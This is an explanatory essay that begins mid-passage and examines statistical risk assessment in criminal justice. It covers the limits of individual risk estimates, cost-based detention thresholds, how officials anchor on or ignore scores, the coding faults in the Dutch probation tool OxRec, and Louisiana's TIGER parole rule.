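θ̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of people, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With a rate of 0.35 and 116 people, the formula gives an interval of 27% to 44%. For the individual interval, Hart, Michie and Cooke kept the rate at 0.35 and set n to 1.

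Hanson and Howard replied in 2010 that the width of individual intervals does not measure the quality of a tool. A person either reoffends or does not, so a range meant to contain the outcome 95% of the time has to include both possibilities unless the chance of reoffending is below 5% or above 95%. A test that reliably separated people with a 94% chance of reoffending from people with a 6% chance would transform criminal justice, but it would give everyone the same individual interval. This is a good argument against judging tools by intervals for the outcome, but it does not quite answer the original claim, which was about a range for the person's probability.

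Imrey and Dawid answer that claim directly: no such range can exist. Setting n to 1 describes a sample of one person, 35% of whom reoffended. More fundamentally, the data do not contain the necessary information. Imrey and Dawid compare two imaginary populations:

- Every member has a 60% chance of reoffending.
- 60% of the members are certain to reoffend and 40% are certain not to.

No amount of data with one outcome per person can distinguish a population in which everyone has a 60% chance of reoffending from one in which 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the rest are certain not to. For two people drawn at random from either population, the chance that both reoffend is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, the chance that exactly one does is 48%, and the chance that neither does is 16%. Larger samples match in the same way.

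Watching ten people through five similar periods each would show whether six were certain to offend and four certain not to, or whether each had a 60% chance. In the first case, each person would offend every time or never, while in the second, most would have a mixed record. Doctors can make repeated observations like these for migraines or epileptic seizures, but a court cannot release a man five times to see how often he is violent.

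So the calculation by Hart, Michie and Cooke fails, but part of their concern is valid, because Ruben's own chance may well differ from 24%. Nobody knows by how much, so they were wrong to calculate a margin of error for it.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives a typical output of COVR, a program that informs expert testimony about committing people to psychiatric care. The output puts a named person's likelihood of violence "between 20 and 32 percent, with a best estimate of 26 percent". Most readers would take this range as limits on that person's chance, but it can only be a range for the rate among people with the same score.

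Imrey and Dawid argue that risk tools can do a lot of good even if they are imprecise about individuals. If courts detain more people from a group that is often violent and fewer from a group that seldom is, there will be less violence and fewer harmless people in custody. They are right about the totals, but this does not give anyone in the first group a reason to think that the court has judged him correctly. Imrey and Dawid also accept that a democracy may put other values ahead of accurate prediction.

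### What an individual's risk could mean

Dawid doubts that there is a true individual risk to estimate. The usual estimate is the rate among similar people, but that rate depends on which similarities are used. Men of Ruben's age have a different rate from men of his age who misuse drugs. Once the description includes everything about Ruben, he is the only person in the group, and there is no rate to observe. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

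Dawid instead starts from forecasts and tests them against what happens. Suppose it rains every second day. A forecaster who announces a 50% chance every evening is right on average, but on the odd-numbered days it rains either always or never. Dawid therefore requires the forecasts to match the observed frequency in every subset of days that the forecaster could pick out using their own information. He shows that any two forecasters who use the same information and pass all these tests must eventually give nearly the same percentages.

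This comes close to defining an individual's risk, but only relative to a body of information. It also holds only in the long run, so it never determines the risk of one particular person. No method is guaranteed to produce forecasts that pass.

On this view, 24% can be right for a reader who knows only Ruben's thirteen answers and wrong for an officer who also knows that Ruben threatened someone last week. Dawid would have the officer use that knowledge. But he warns that forecasts based on more detailed information are harder to test, and that professionals are often far too confident in their own judgement. A tool that deliberately uses only a few facts loses some insight, but people can check its percentages.

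### What a category hides

On OxRec's scale for reoffending of any kind, a 31% chance and a 49% chance are both "medium", although 18 more people in every 100 would reoffend at the higher figure. A 51% chance is "high", although only 2 more in every 100 would reoffend than at 49%. A judge who sees only the labels can't tell 31% from 49%, but will see 49% and 51% as different levels of risk.

No tool is accurate enough to make the small difference meaningful. The rate in the VRAG's sixth category is 44%, based on 96 people, with an interval of 34% to 54%. Singh and Castillo's models disagreed mostly about people near the cut-off, so labels are least stable there. One different answer on the form, or the choice between two equally good models, can change "medium" to "high".

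Imrey and Dawid call risk categories arbitrary. Developers choose them partly because they are easy to communicate. Statistical models usually predict less well with categories than with the original scores.

Officials can also use a label without the reasoning that accompanied it. Singh and Castillo cite reports from Catalonia that professional teams lowered a high RisCanvi rating and justified the change, but prosecutors still quoted the tool's original rating when they opposed parole. In Louisiana, a label alone can bar a prisoner from parole.

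### Deriving the threshold from costs

Whether to act at 20% or at 50% depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Let C(wrong action) be the cost of acting against someone who would not have had the outcome, and C(missed case) the cost of leaving alone someone who goes on to have it. If the person's chance is p, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C(wrong action), and the expected cost of not acting is p × C(missed case). Acting is better when

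$$p \times C(\text{missed case}) > (1-p) \times C(\text{wrong action})$$

Collecting the terms with p on one side gives the threshold:

$$p > \frac{C(\text{wrong action})}{C(\text{wrong action}) + C(\text{missed case})}$$

Suppose a probation service is deciding whether to put men like Ruben under close supervision, and it judges a missed violent offence to be four times as bad as needless supervision. It should then supervise men whose chance of a violent offence is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If each needless supervision counts as one unit of harm, supervising 100 men with a 24% chance does 76 units of harm, because 76 of them are supervised needlessly. Supervising none of them does 24 × 4 = 96 units, so the service should supervise them. For 100 men with an 18% chance, supervising them all does 82 units and supervising none does 72, so the service should not supervise them.

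If the service instead judged a missed offence to be three times as bad, the threshold would be 25% and the service should leave Ruben alone, even though his record and the model would be the same.

Like the number needed to detain, the formula assumes that acting always prevents the outcome. If supervision stopped only half the offences, each missed case would in effect count for two instead of four, and the threshold would rise to 33%. The formula also assumes that the percentage is right. If the tool's figure were twice the true risk, Ruben's real chance would be 12%, well below the 20% threshold.

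By the same formula, anyone who acts at a threshold t is treating a missed case as (1 − t)/t times as bad as a wrong action. OxRec labels a chance of violence "high" above 30%, so a service that acted on that label would be treating a missed case as about 2.3 times as bad as a wrong action. For reoffending of any kind, "high" starts at 50%, so the service would be treating the two errors as equally bad. Detaining people whose flag is correct 11% of the time makes sense only if a missed violent arrest is at least eight times as bad as a needless detention.

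Technical decisions can set this ratio without anyone discussing it. Singh and Castillo recommend giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of their models assigns, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with the single scales they had fitted first, this lowers the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43% to 28%, but raises the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Among the 2019 releases, that is about 203 fewer wrong flags and 77 more missed cases, so the change is an improvement only if a missed case is less than about 2.6 times as bad as a wrong flag. A service that had judged a missed case four times as bad should reject it.

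Singh and Castillo openly defend their preference. Their policy does best on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders whom a model classifies correctly. Because only 29% reoffended, this measure gives each missed reoffender about 2.4 times the weight of each person wrongly flagged.

American law does not settle how the harm of a needless detention compares with that of a missed offence. Pollanen cites a survey in which federal judges put "clear and convincing evidence", the standard for dangerousness in federal bail law, at about 75% on average. Detaining people only when their risk of violence reached 75% would treat a needless detention as three times as bad as a missed offence. But courts do not usually express dangerousness as a probability, and Pollanen cites legal research that found no consensus on how much risk justifies detention.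 One cost-benefit analysis he cites put the threshold well above 50%.

When software labels Ruben's risk "high", it applies a threshold that someone chose, and the reader cannot see where it was set or why. The model produced only the 24%. Calling that "high" depends on a judgement about how much needless supervision or detention is acceptable to prevent one offence, but the label makes that judgement sound like something the model discovered about Ruben.

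The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan similarly argues, in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2026), that people present attempts to remove unfairness from algorithms as technical when there is often no neutral solution, only a trade-off between the needs of different people. He also points to an older debate about whether a state may lock people up for crimes they have not yet committed. The formula cannot help with that question, because it assumes that preventing enough offences can justify needless detention. Anyone who rejects that assumption will object to the formula whatever ratio it uses.

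## How officials read and weigh a score

An official can misuse a risk score in three ways, and what prevents one of them may do nothing about the others:

- The score is wrong and the official follows it. If a programmer's misplaced sign gives a woman 54% instead of 9%, her probation officer may recommend close supervision even though nothing in the interview pointed to violence.
- The score is right and the official misreads it. Ruben's 24% turns into "likely to be violent" in a report.
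- The official reads a correct score correctly but uses it to answer some other question. A judge might treat the 24% as a reason to punish Ruben more, or as evidence that supervision would help him. OxRec estimates neither what he deserves nor what would change his behaviour.

Officials also disregard scores that would have improved their decisions, and the evidence for this is at least as good as the evidence that they trust scores blindly.

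### Base rates and anchoring

Base-rate neglect means judging a case by its details and ignoring how common the outcome is. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, lists it among the errors that jurors and judges make in experiments with written cases, but cites only one study of it, from 2000. How much the error matters depends on the form of the score. A calibrated percentage already includes the base rate, so a reader who accepts Ruben's 24% doesn't need to adjust for it. With a flag or a "high" label, the reader has to supply the base rate.

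People without any score seem to find this hard. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed each of them short profiles of 25 real American defendants. The participants estimated, in steps of 10%, the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. One group also saw the estimate of a statistical model, which had an AUC of 0.67, about the same as tools that courts use. Better estimates earned more money, according to this formula:

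$$\text{reward} = 1 - (\text{prediction} - \text{outcome})^2$$

The outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or had a new arrest, and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 30% earns 0.91 if the outcome is 0 and 0.51 if it is 1.

| | People without the score | People with the score | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positive rate at a threshold of 50% | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

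In the data the profiles came from, 29.8% of defendants missed court or had a new arrest. If the same was true of the defendants in the experiment, someone who answered 30% every time without reading the profiles would have earned about 0.79. The unaided participants did worse than that, and those who saw the score did no better. Base-rate neglect or inconsistency could explain this.

The same experiment shows how strongly a number can pull on a judgement. For each defendant, Green and Chen compared the average estimate of people who saw the score (t) with the average estimate of people who did not (c) and with the score itself (r):

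$$\text{influence} = \frac{t - c}{r - c}$$

Suppose the score is 30%, and people estimate 50% without seeing it and 38% after seeing it. The score's influence is then 12/20, or 0.6. The actual average influence was 0.61, so participants gave the score more weight than their own judgement. Of the 156 who described their method, 79 started from the score and adjusted it, 58 formed their own view first, 10 copied the score and 9 ignored it.

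Psychologists call starting from a number and adjusting it "anchoring". Anchoring on the score was not a mistake here, because participants as a whole would have done better to rely on it more. The people who copied the score earned the most (0.81) and those who ignored it earned the least (0.77), although both groups were tiny. Participants also could not tell how accurate the score was, since their ratings of its accuracy had no significant relationship with its actual accuracy on the defendants they had seen. The more confident they were in their own estimates, the worse those estimates tended to be.

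Anchoring does harm when the number is wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova describe a study of sentencing in Maryland, where people had sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. In violent cases, judges were more lenient when the recommendation was mistakenly low, but they tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. A risk score might still be a better anchor than a prosecutor's recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study, from before judges had risk tools, in which judges said they considered many factors in setting bail but seemed to rely almost exclusively on what the prosecutor recommended.

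### Testing for automation bias

Automation bias takes two forms. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong flag despite information that contradicts it.

Agreement with an AI's recommendations is a poor measure of automation bias, because it also counts people who would have given the same answer unaided. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, uses this measure. Unaided agreement can be common. In the randomised trial behind *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), an American judge's decisions matched the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment in just under 70% of cases, but seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points.

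A better test gives people advice that conflicts with other evidence. In experiments published by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in 2023, participants assessed a teacher and received a prediction of the teacher's performance that contradicted the rest of the file. Those told that an algorithm had made the prediction were no more likely to follow it than those told that a human expert had. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, but people could still give too much weight to advice from either source.

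A software fault in Allegheny County's child protection tool set some inputs to zero, so call screeners saw wrong scores in some real cases. Fogliato and colleagues found that screeners departed from the tool's recommendation more often when the score was wrong, and in particular did not overlook cases whose risk it understated. They had heard the caller's account, which the model did not use, and could look up the family's records. There was a slight tendency towards automation bias when a supervisor had to approve a decision not to investigate. The results are encouraging, but many of the errors were mild, and an official who sees only the score could not notice an error.

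### Following advice that fits

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits what one already believes. In their second experiment, they varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether they were told it came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers did not find this pattern when they repeated the test with Dutch civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which they suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. The evidence that officials in particular follow advice more readily when it fits ethnic stereotypes is therefore weaker than accounts of this research often imply.

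Other experiments did find that professionals follow advice selectively. *‘Just like I thought’* reports a test in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock system for predicting crime. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not change their trust. This habit protects against bad advice that an officer recognises as bad, but it also means that a good system will seldom correct an officer's prejudice, because the officer will reject advice that contradicts it.

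An experiment in which 340 judges passed simulated sentences supports the same conclusion. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one, as summarised in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021).

In Green and Chen's own 2019 experiment, a score higher than people's unaided estimate had more influence when the defendant was Black (0.68) than when the defendant was white (0.54). This gap is statistically significant but imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.25. When the score was lower than the unaided estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for both groups. Participants also went above the score more often for Black defendants (30% of estimates) than for white ones (22%). That difference came from features such as earlier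 arrests and missed court dates, not directly from race. The score already reflected those features, so participants who raised their estimates because of them were counting them twice. An officer who reads Ruben's 24% and adds something for his earlier violent convictions makes the same mistake.

### A better prediction can lead to a different policy

A decision to detain someone involves a prediction of risk and a judgement about how much risk justifies detention. Supporters of risk tools usually assume that a score improves the prediction without changing the judgement. Green and Chen tested this assumption in 2021 with 2,140 lay people. Some decided whether to detain defendants before trial, and others decided whether to approve government loans for home improvements.

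In the pretrial setting, the score made predictions slightly more accurate, raising the average reward from 0.72 to 0.75. It also changed what participants did at a given level of perceived risk. With r as the perceived risk in tens of percentage points, so that 30% is 3, the fitted odds of detention were:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{detain})}{1-P(\text{detain})} = \begin{cases} -2.74 + 0.60\,r & \text{without the score} \\ -3.88 + 0.87\,r & \text{with the score} \end{cases}$$

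When participants judged a defendant's risk to be 30%, the chance of detention was about 28% without the score and 22% with it. At a perceived risk of 60%, it was about 70% without the score and 79% with it. For the same perceived risk, the score made participants more lenient when that risk was below about 42% and harsher when it was above.

It is debatable whether this is a harm. Detention fell from 44.5% to 42.1% overall, and fell for both Black and white defendants. But it fell further for white defendants, and Green and Chen estimate by simulation that the change in how people weighed risk widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 percentage points. No legislature had voted for that change. People who think judges should base detention on risk might welcome the steeper curve, but those who think liberty should usually prevail would not.

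The loan decisions are harder to defend. Seeing the score lowered participants' average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3% and made their predictions more accurate. In the simulation, better predictions alone would have lowered the rejection rate to about 15%, but it stayed about the same (22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it). Participants had become more averse to risk. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had a 9% chance of rejection without the score and a 19% chance with it.

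Participants who had seen a score gave risk more weight but did not seem to notice, and they expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not seen one. They were lay people in an online experiment, with no professional training and no real defendant in front of them, so the size of these effects may not carry over to officials. But the experiment shows that an accurate score, correctly read, can still shift a decision that depends on more than prediction.

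The mismatch between what a score measures and what officials must decide is plainer in child protection. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a county in the western United States whose tool scores a family from its past records and leaves out the allegation in the current call. By law, the screening team must decide whether that allegation amounts to harm or a substantial risk of imminent harm. A report can be trivial even when the family has an alarming history, or grave when it has none.

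### How the caveats get lost

Suppose an analyst uses a Swedish formula, adjusted to Dutch records, and reports that 24% of men with Ruben's answers had a new violent offence within two years. The software prints 24% and "medium". A probation officer summarises this as "medium risk of violence", and a prosecutor tells the court that the probation service considers Ruben a risk. Each statement fairly shortens the one before it, but the court never hears the percentage or the two-year period, and it can't tell that the estimate came from a formula.

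The evidence for this step is mostly cases like the one in Catalonia, where prosecutors quoted a RisCanvi rating that the professional team had already lowered. Lungu and Johnson write in Salon that once a policing system signals a possible threat, officers stop asking how certain the prediction is and ask what to do about it. In October 2025, a camera system in Baltimore mistook a teenager's bag of Doritos for a gun. Police drew their weapons and handcuffed him before a search turned up the crisps. Such cases show that caveats can get lost, with serious consequences, but not how often this happens. Lungu and Johnson's research with police chiefs found that some forces have strict rules on when technology may supplement or replace an officer's discretion, while others have none.

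Recommendations omit the caveats by design. According to a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis article on the economist Alex Albright's research, a prediction gives the probability of an outcome, whereas a recommendation specifies which groups should have to post money bail and which should not. A recommendation therefore includes a judgement about acceptable risk that a percentage leaves open.

### Blame

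Recommendations also affect who gets the blame. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright argues that a judge who releases someone on a tool's advice has less to answer for if the person then offends. The data fit this explanation but do not measure what the judges feared.

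Albright's result shows that fear of blame can lead officials to release more people if the tool recommends release. The usual worry is that this fear will make them obey high-risk flags. The result also qualifies Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance by judges. A tool can sway many close decisions and still have a small average effect, because most cases are clear either way.

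Requiring officials to justify their decisions can make them defer to a score less or more. Fogliato and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias, but the slight bias in their own study appeared in cases where officials needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The effect probably depends on which decisions officials must justify. Those who must defend every decision have a reason to check the score, while those who must give reasons only for departing from it, as Dutch probation officers do with OxRec, can avoid that work by agreeing with it.

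Public opinion may not put much pressure on officials to check scores. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people in two experiments to judge sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants saw decisions by a machine as less fair than decisions by a human. Human review of the machine's recommendation closed this gap overall, even when the review was minimal, but only partly in some groups.

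### When officials ignore the score

People tolerate an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Some prefer human judgement even after seeing evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. Fogliato and colleagues review research in which people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it repeat the same mistake, and are more willing to use it when they have some control over it. Green and Chen (2021) cite fieldwork in which judges resisted risk tools because they disliked the idea of being replaced or watched.

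Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in one laboratory study people changed their prediction after seeing an algorithm's advice in only 7% of cases. That share is of all cases, including those where people already agreed with the advice. The influence of 0.61 in Green and Chen's experiment measures how far people moved their estimates when they differed from the model's, so the two results don't contradict each other.

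Field studies also find that scores have limited influence. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, seeing the score had small effects that faded over time. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial with 4,681 cases, found that child protection workers made better use of investigations without following the scores mechanically. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found that caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores and disregarded middling ones.

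Studies reviewed by Fogliato and colleagues associate over-reliance with complex tasks and time pressure, which make checking hardest. They also report that people's reliance on a system depends on how accurate they are told it is, as well as on how accurate they find it. Training that praises a tool would therefore probably make officials follow it more, whether or not the praise is true. The danger is much greater when a hurried caseworker gets an extreme score from a tool she has heard is highly accurate than when she gets a middling score in a case she knows well.

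### Do people with a model do better than either alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in fields ranging from medicine to the detection of fake reviews. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. In tasks that required a choice between fixed options, that shortfall was 0.27.

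The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (by 0.46 over the people alone). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One set of experiments in the pool shows both patterns, with the same interface and a model that was right 73% of the time in each task:

| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
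|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the model is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule the model in the wrong cases. This fits Green and Chen's finding that participants could not judge the score's accuracy and did worse than the model alone.

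For a court, the gain over people alone is the more relevant comparison, because the law leaves the decision to a judge. But that gain is an average across experiments with very different results, and nearly all of the tasks had a correct answer, which the decision to detain a defendant does not. It is also unsettled whether judges or tools predict better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed results in both laboratory and field comparisons, so nobody can say in advance which of the two patterns a courtroom will follow.

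Pooled results from working justice systems are more modest and less reliable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk tools were associated with lower odds of incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and of reoffending (0.85). If half of a group would otherwise have gone to prison, an odds ratio of 0.63 would reduce that share to about 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and agencies that adopt a risk tool to imprison fewer people may also be changing other practices at the same time.

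## Detention, sentencing, parole and arrest

For about seven years, the Dutch probation services' version of OxRec never calculated a risk as its developers had intended. The Inspectorate of Justice and Security discovered this in 2025 by examining the program code and reported it in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* in February 2026. Some errors came from the services' own software, and others from how the services and the developers had adapted a Swedish formula to the Netherlands.

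### The faults in OxRec

OxRec has one formula for people who have been in prison and another for people who have not. The probation software swapped them, so the percentages were too low for prisoners and too high for suspects and people with community sentences. The software would have scored Ruben, who is about to leave prison, with the formula for people who have not been in prison.

A second fault happened to cancel the first for people who had spent less than six months in prison. The software counted them as not detained, so the swap gave them the prisoners' formula, which was the right one. The third fault was a wrong weight for drug misuse, which added 0.512 instead of 0.571 to the total in the calculation for reoffending of any kind. If that formula has the same scale as the one for violence, the mistake lowers a 50% chance to about 48%, which changes the label from "high" to "medium".

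All three faults had been in the software since 2018. At the recent rate of 43,500 uses a year, it would have produced roughly 300,000 assessments in that time. According to the Inspectorate, the services had too few software tests to catch the mistakes. Officers would also have found the mistakes hard to notice, because they often never learn whether the people they assess reoffend.

Correct software would not have solved everything. The original OxRec also asks about migration background and severe mental illness, such as psychosis, and the Dutch version asks about neither. The services left out migration background because using it would have discriminated directly by ethnicity. The records for the Dutch validation study contained no information on severe mental illness. But the weights for all the other answers stayed as they were, and the formula simply fills in the two missing ones:

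- Everyone gets 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. If the full weight were 0.40, each person would get 0.123, although the original model would give some people 0.40 and the rest nothing.
- Everyone counts as free of severe mental illness. An officer who knows that a man has psychoses cannot enter it, and his score is too low as a result.

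This is a normal way to estimate the average risk of a population, but it produces errors when an officer applies the formula to one person. The sound way to drop a variable is to refit all the weights without it, because each weight depends on which other variables are in the model. The services never did this, although they could have used the records they had collected since 2018.

The remaining weights come from data on Swedish prisoners in custody between 2001 and 2009. Dutch officers apply them to suspects and to people who have never been in prison, and define eleven of the thirteen items differently. For example, the Swedish definition counted a person as employed if he had at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch one also includes volunteering and caring for one's children. The AUC fell from 0.75 in the Swedish data to 0.68 in the Dutch, and the developers thought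 the changed definitions might have contributed.

### How many scores were wrong

To measure the combined effect, the Inspectorate scored each of the roughly 2.9 million possible combinations of answers twice, once with the correct formulas and weights and once using the probation services' method.

| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage too low | 75% of combinations | 58% of combinations |
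| Average error when too low | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average error when too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Correct category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

About 21% of the risk categories for reoffending of any kind were wrong, and two thirds of those were too low. For violent reoffending, about 6% were wrong. OxRec's two formulas for violence differ less, so swapping them caused smaller errors.

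Some accounts put the share of recommendations with a wrongly estimated risk higher, at about a quarter. Security Management's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, a Dutch trade press report, gives this figure, and a member of parliament attributed it to the Inspectorate in *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026). The state secretary answered with figures of 21% and 6%.

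The 21% is a share of possible combinations of answers, not of people. A combination that describes thousands of prisoners counts as much as one that describes nobody. Half of the simulated cases therefore have a severe mental illness, far more than among real offenders. The Dutch version underestimates these people's risk, so the simulation probably exaggerates how often scores were too low.

The standard of comparison is also questionable, because the "correct" scores in the simulation use migration background, which the services had removed to comply with the Dutch constitution. Some of the 21% are therefore departures from a version of OxRec that Dutch officers could not lawfully have used.

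Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, disputed the findings in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). He said that the developers had no part in the local software errors, that they had adapted the model to Dutch data, and that the Inspectorate had overstated the effect. In his simulation of 100,000 people, predicted risk differed by about 1% on average. He added that at most 3% of people in comparable groups have a severe mental illness.

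Fazel is right about the software, but the developers took part in the other decisions. They carried out the Dutch validation study and supplied the 30.75% figure. His second point is partly right. The developers had adjusted the percentages to Dutch reoffending rates, but the weights, which determine how people rank, are still the Swedish ones.

Many labels could also be wrong despite his average of 1%, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In the Inspectorate's results for any reoffending, the estimates average only about 2 points too low, yet a fifth of the categories are wrong. And 3% of 43,500 assessments is still about 1,300 a year in which OxRec would leave out a severe mental illness.

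The services could get a better estimate by running the correct formulas on the answers that officers have entered since 2018 and counting how many real people would have had a different label. Only the effect of the two missing variables would remain unknown.

### What probation officers did with the score

Officers have to complete OxRec in every case. The software puts the percentages and categories into the report automatically, so officers cannot quietly leave them out. Officers complete OxRec after gathering information about work, housing and attitudes. They see the result and then enter a final judgement as the next step. The Inspectorate considers this an anchoring risk. A simple alternative would be for officers to record their own judgement before they see the score.

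Official guidance describes OxRec as a supplement to professional judgement, but a training podcast advised officers not to push the tool aside and told them that their own judgement is as reliable as tossing a coin. The services argue in the Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* that research favours combining a tool with professional judgement over relying on experience alone. That does not make an officer's judgement worthless, and OxRec's own AUC of 0.68 is closer to a coin toss (0.5) than to a perfect ranking (1).

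The podcast also suggested that when OxRec gives "low" and the officer thinks "medium", the officer should check whether the percentage is only one or two points below the boundary and adjust their judgement accordingly. Looking at the percentage as well as the label is a good habit, but the software's percentages for any reoffending were typically off by about five points, so a distance of one or two points was not meaningful.

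In 2023 and 2024, officers' final judgement matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases, although they might often have reached the same conclusion without it. The Inspectorate interviewed five officers. Officers reported that OxRec counts as much as their own assessment, leaves them less to think through and justify, and is sometimes decisive in doubtful cases. Some also stressed that they still have to give full reasons and can depart from it. Researchers at the VU university in Amsterdam found that the score and the criminal record influenced the final judgement most, and that for violence the score had more influence than anything else.

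The software faults could be used to test for over-reliance, though nobody seems to have done so. If officers were checking the scores, they should have departed from OxRec's category more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found this pattern among call screeners in Allegheny County when the county's tool malfunctioned. The Dutch records could show whether probation officers did the same.

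Officers were poorly equipped to check the scores because the software does not show them the weights. An officer who sees "high" cannot tell whether it comes mainly from a man's earlier violence or from his age, income and neighbourhood. Using income and neighbourhood is also a legal problem because both can stand in for ethnicity. When the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned about the neighbourhood score in 2020, the services answered that it changes the result by only 0 to 2% on average. But a variable that adds so little to the prediction is hard to justify if it may disadvantage people from ethnic minorities.

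Labels are also hard to compare in the files of men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, because the tools don't share a scale. Officers use three additional tools for these men, including the STATIC-99R, and the software shows only a category and the points for each answer. On the STATIC-99R, "high" starts at a 19.6% chance of reoffending. A chance of 24%, like Ruben's, would be "high" on that tool, "medium" on OxRec's scale for violence and "low" on its scale for any reoffending. Final judgements matched the sexual offence tools in 82.1% of cases, slightly more often than they matched OxRec.

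### No one can trace the effect on sentences

The Inspectorate found 97 published judgments that mention OxRec's results. All of them refer to the prediction of reoffending of any kind, which has the larger errors. The judgments gave the risk category, but only a few also gave the percentage. The true number of judgments that mention OxRec must be higher, because Dutch courts publish only a selection of their judgments.

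Nobody knows whether a wrong category ever changed a sentence. The Inspectorate did not study how far the scores influenced officers' recommendations, or how prosecutors and judges weighed them. The government has ruled out finding out later. In the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter to parliament, the state secretary for justice argued that every recommendation rests on a human judgement that cannot be reconstructed afterwards.

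That is true of any single case, but a statistical comparison would still be possible. A man whose score should have been 51% but was printed as 49% is very similar to one whose printed score was 51%. If courts treated many such pairs differently, the label would be the likely reason.

A spokeswoman for the Dutch Council for the Judiciary said, in Welingelichte Kringen's *Slachtofferhulp over kritiek op reclassering*, that judges base a sentence on all the facts, of which the recommendation is only one. The victim support organisation Slachtofferhulp was more worried about scores that were too low, which could have led to earlier leave, lighter conditions or less supervision. But the swapped formulas raised the scores of people who had not been in prison, some of whom were suspects no court had convicted.

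The Inspectorate gave the services its first findings in July 2025. The services corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but did not suspend OxRec until 12 February 2026, about seven months and 25,000 assessments after the warning. The state secretary said officers first needed new working arrangements. During the suspension, officers assess risk without the tool and have a colleague review the result. The services intend to bring OxRec back once they have made all the improvements, and they are repeating the Dutch validation.

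The delay shows how dependent an organisation can become on a tool it describes as only a support. Every officer could disagree with OxRec's assessments, but the services did not feel able to work without the tool at short notice.

### Louisiana's binding score

Dutch officers could overrule OxRec, but Louisiana's parole board cannot overrule TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). Since August 2024, only prisoners whom TIGER rates as low risk may ask the board for parole. ProPublica investigated the change with Verite News in 2025 and consulted seven national experts, who knew of no other state that automatically excludes large numbers of prisoners this way.

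Two months before Calvin Alexander's parole hearing, prison officials wrote to him that he was no longer eligible for parole because his TIGER risk score was moderate. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. His disciplinary record was clean, and his daughter had prepared a room for him.

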